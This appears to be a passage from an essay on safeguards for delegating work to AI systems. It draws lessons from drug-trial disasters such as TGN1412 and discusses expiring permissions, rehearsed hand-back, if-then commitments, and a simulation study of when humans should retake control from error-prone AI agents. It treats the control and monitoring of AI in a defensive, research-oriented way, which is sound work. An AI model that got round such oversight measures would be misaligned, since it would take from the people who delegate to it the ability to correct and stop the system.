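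### The TGN1412 trial

On March 13, 2006, at a private research unit in London, six healthy men received TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system, and two others received a placebo. The developer, TeGenero, seemed cautious. In *TGN1412*, Attarwala (2010) reports that the dose was 500 times smaller than the one found safe in animals. TeGenero planned to raise the dose with each new group of volunteers.

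But it left almost no time between the men in the first group. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) puts the first infusion at 8:00 and the sixth at 9:00. Symptoms began one to two hours after a man received the drug, and by midnight all six needed intensive care. Attarwala writes that the first man was already ill when the sixth received his dose, which is hard to reconcile with those times. In either case, nobody had planned to wait and see how one man reacted before giving the drug to the next.

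If staff in a drug trial dose someone every ten minutes and a reaction takes an hour to appear, six people will have had the drug before the first falls ill. Waiting more than two hours after the first dose would limit that number to one. CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports that a British government expert group therefore recommended giving the first dose of a risky new drug to one person and allowing time for a reaction. Trials of such drugs now commonly stagger the first doses in this way.

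The trial's outside reviewers missed the problem. The ethics committee asked how the company had calculated the volunteers' pay and whether it would screen them for HIV, but neither the committee nor the regulator's medical assessor questioned the interval.

Staggered doses would not have prevented an earlier disaster that Attarwala describes. Researchers gave the hepatitis B drug fialuridine to 43 patients for two or four weeks and at first saw no liver damage. In a longer trial, one patient suddenly developed liver damage in week 13. The researchers stopped the drug for everyone, but the harm was already under way and nobody could undo it. Seven more patients became severely ill. Five of them died, and the other two survived only because they received liver transplants.

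### Counterparts for AI delegation

Several measures could do for delegation what these rules do for drugs. An if-then commitment (last row) is a promise to take a specified action if a specified warning sign appears.

| Measure | What people do | Condition it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline comparison at set dates | Compare the present with the state before delegation began | Harm shows soon |
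| Tests without AI | Have employees do a sample of the work unaided | Harm shows soon |
| Rehearsed hand-back | Switch the system off and run everything without it | Steps can be undone |
| Expiring authority | Let each permission lapse unless someone renews it | Response outpaces the next step |
| Cap on the delegated share | Keep a minimum share of the work for people | Harm is bounded, and steps can be undone |
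| If-then commitment with an outside judge | Let someone else decide whether the sign has appeared | Response outpaces the next step |

The evidence for most of these measures is indirect. The study of weather posts gives a good reason to write down a baseline, but it doesn't show that managers who read the baseline will act on it. The Polish colonoscopy researchers could detect a possible loss of skill only because the doctors still did some examinations without AI, so unaided tests can reveal a decline, though it is less clear whether they prevent one.

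Tomašev and colleagues go further than testing and suggest sometimes giving people work that an AI system could do more efficiently, purely to keep them in practice. A cap on the share of work delegated to AI would do this all the time, and in Huang and Vishnoi's model a low enough cap prevents skill from collapsing. Both ideas are plausible, but neither has been properly tested in a workplace.

Rehearsed hand-back has perhaps the weakest evidence, but the reason for it is strong. A developer can restore an earlier version of a model, as Anthropic did, but a company can't restore its clerical staff the same way.

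For high-stakes work, Tomašev and colleagues propose permissions that last only as long as the task, and "circuit breakers" that cancel them if a system's record suddenly worsens. Permissions could also lapse whenever a vendor replaces the underlying model, because lessons from the old model may not carry over to the new one. The other measures do little to address this problem. Renewal could become a formality, however. Users of Claude Code seem to scrutinise whole plans more closely than single actions, so a few substantial renewals a year would probably get more thought than daily ones.

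If-then commitments have the longest record, because every dose-escalation rule in drug trials is an if-then commitment. The TGN1412 drug trial shows that an outside judge can ask the wrong questions. AI companies' commitments have mostly had no outside judge.

### When to take control back

The calculation for the 3+3 rule assumes that one patient's reaction doesn't make the next patient's more likely. An AI agent's errors may cluster, because the agent builds on its earlier mistakes. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) tested this on two sets of AI agent records. Statistical models predicted later incidents better when they included recent ones. The evidence is modest, since one test covered only 52 incidents and the researchers call their labels provisional.

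They then simulated a project that either a person or an AI system can run. Put simply, incidents occur at the rate

μ + (1 − e)H,

where μ is the ordinary rate, H is the extra rate caused by recent incidents, and e is how much effort someone puts into checking, from 0 to 1. H jumps after each incident and then fades. If the ordinary rate is one incident a month and recent trouble has added three, moderate checking (e = 0.5) brings the total down from 4 to 2.5. Even perfect checking can't bring it below 1.

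Yan and colleagues trained a program to decide when to switch control between the person and the AI system, weighing progress on the project against staff costs, the risk of instability and a penalty for each switch. The program did better than leaving either one in charge throughout. It typically became more likely to put the person in charge after an incident, and more likely to return control to the AI after a quiet period.

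The share of time the person should be in charge depended heavily on the assumptions. When the AI system started in charge, the person's share was 0.9% with half the baseline amount of error clustering, 46.4% with the baseline amount and 73.6% with one and a half times the baseline. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 0.75 to 1.25 times its baseline cut the person's share from 76.0% to 13.7%. A manager who doesn't know how strongly errors cluster in her office therefore can't use this study to set a target for that share.

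When the handover fee was high, whoever started in charge tended to stay in charge, so a project that began under AI control spent less time under human control. Rehearsing the hand-back is one way to keep the fee low.

All these shares come from a simulation in which the supervisor learns of each incident immediately. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that if the supervisor learned of them late, incidents could accumulate before anyone took over, which might make steady supervision more valuable. Such a delay preceded the Hugging Face breach. The simulated person also stays just as competent after a long absence. The model has no emergency stop, which a real office would also need.

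### Three measures in the payments office

Suppose in January 2027 the office is at step 3. The system pays bills under $500, and the manager wants to raise the limit to $5,000. The board first agrees on three conditions.

The first is a rehearsal of handing the work back to people. On January 13, the manager switches the system off for a day, and two employees she picks that morning pay 60 bills by hand in six hours. She repeats this every quarter. If the two employees fail to finish within eight hours, the system gets no new authority and the company must replace any clerk who leaves. Both restrictions last until two employees pass again. If the work took 15 minutes longer each quarter, no single result would look alarming, but the office would fail the test in April 2029. It would also fail at the end of step 7, because only one clerk would be left.

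The second is an expiry date. The $5,000 ceiling takes effect on February 1 and drops back to $500 after July 31 unless the finance director signs a renewal. By the review on July 1, the system has made 500 payments of between $500 and $5,000, about 100 a month, and nobody has found an error. But suppliers can take three months to report one, so the manager uses the method for late reactions. She counts the 200 payments from February and March in full and the 300 later ones as half on average, which gives 350. If 1% of payments were wrong, there would be only about a 3% chance of finding no errors in that many, so the finance director can reasonably renew.

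The third is an if-then commitment, which the company's outside auditor judges. Every quarter, the auditor slips 20 faulty drafts among the larger payments that clerks still check. If they miss more than three, the ceiling can't rise, and each clerk gets fewer drafts a day until they pass a repeat test. Clerks who normally catch 90% of faults will pass 87% of the time. Those who catch 70% will pass 11% of the time, and those who catch half will almost never pass. This test distinguishes good checking from bad much better than the 3+3 rule distinguishes safe doses from dangerous ones, because the auditor can invent as many faulty drafts as she likes, whereas doctors have few patients and every reaction hurts someone.

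The rehearsals take eight working days a year in total. Keeping enough people who can pass them costs far more, and it will look wasteful as long as the system works. The plan also lacks a daily limit on payments, which the office still needs, and six months is too short for step 6, because a poor choice of supplier may not show until the contract ends.

### Moving the limit in small steps

A critic can object that the stopping rule itself can change gradually. After a busy quarter, the board might extend the eight-hour limit to eight and a half hours, and a year later to nine. Each change would be small and have a decent reason, as many of the AI companies' revisions did.

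This can happen in medicine too. In the pancreatic cancer trial, the doctors had agreed not to raise the dose until two patients had completed nine weeks of treatment at the lower one. But they started the fifth patient on the higher dose when only one had done so. They didn't explain why in their paper. Yin and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have added up several patients' unfinished follow-up until it equalled two complete ones. If so, they loosened their rule slightly during the trial.

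The best reply is to make the limits harder to change than the decisions they govern. The board could tighten a limit at once but would have to wait a year for a looser one to take effect, so nobody could relax a rule to permit a step they wanted that week. Anyone proposing a change would have to compare it with the original 2027 limit, not the latest version, and the auditor would have to agree. If the office failed its rehearsal in April 2029, a vote that month for a nine-hour limit would not take effect until April 2030. The board could still abolish the arrangement, and competition from a cheaper rival might lead it to. But it would have to do so openly and all at once, which is harder to overlook than a series of half-hour extensions.

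Outsiders must also be able to tell when someone has broken the rule. Yin and colleagues noticed the early increase because the doctors had published each patient's dose and dates. This was the only one of the 61 TITE-CRM trials they reviewed that gave enough detail to reconstruct the decisions. They could reconstruct them for 58 of 76 trials that used rolling 6, a simpler method in which doctors count patients and reactions without a statistical model.

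Jaki and colleagues think doctors should abandon simple counting rules. They cite a comparison in which the 3+3 design gave the best dose to 35% of patients, while more sophisticated designs gave it to 55%. That is a strong argument when everyone involved wants the right answer. But in the payments office, the people who apply the rule will often want to take the next step, so a crude eight-hour limit that any board member can check may be safer than a better formula that only the manager understands.
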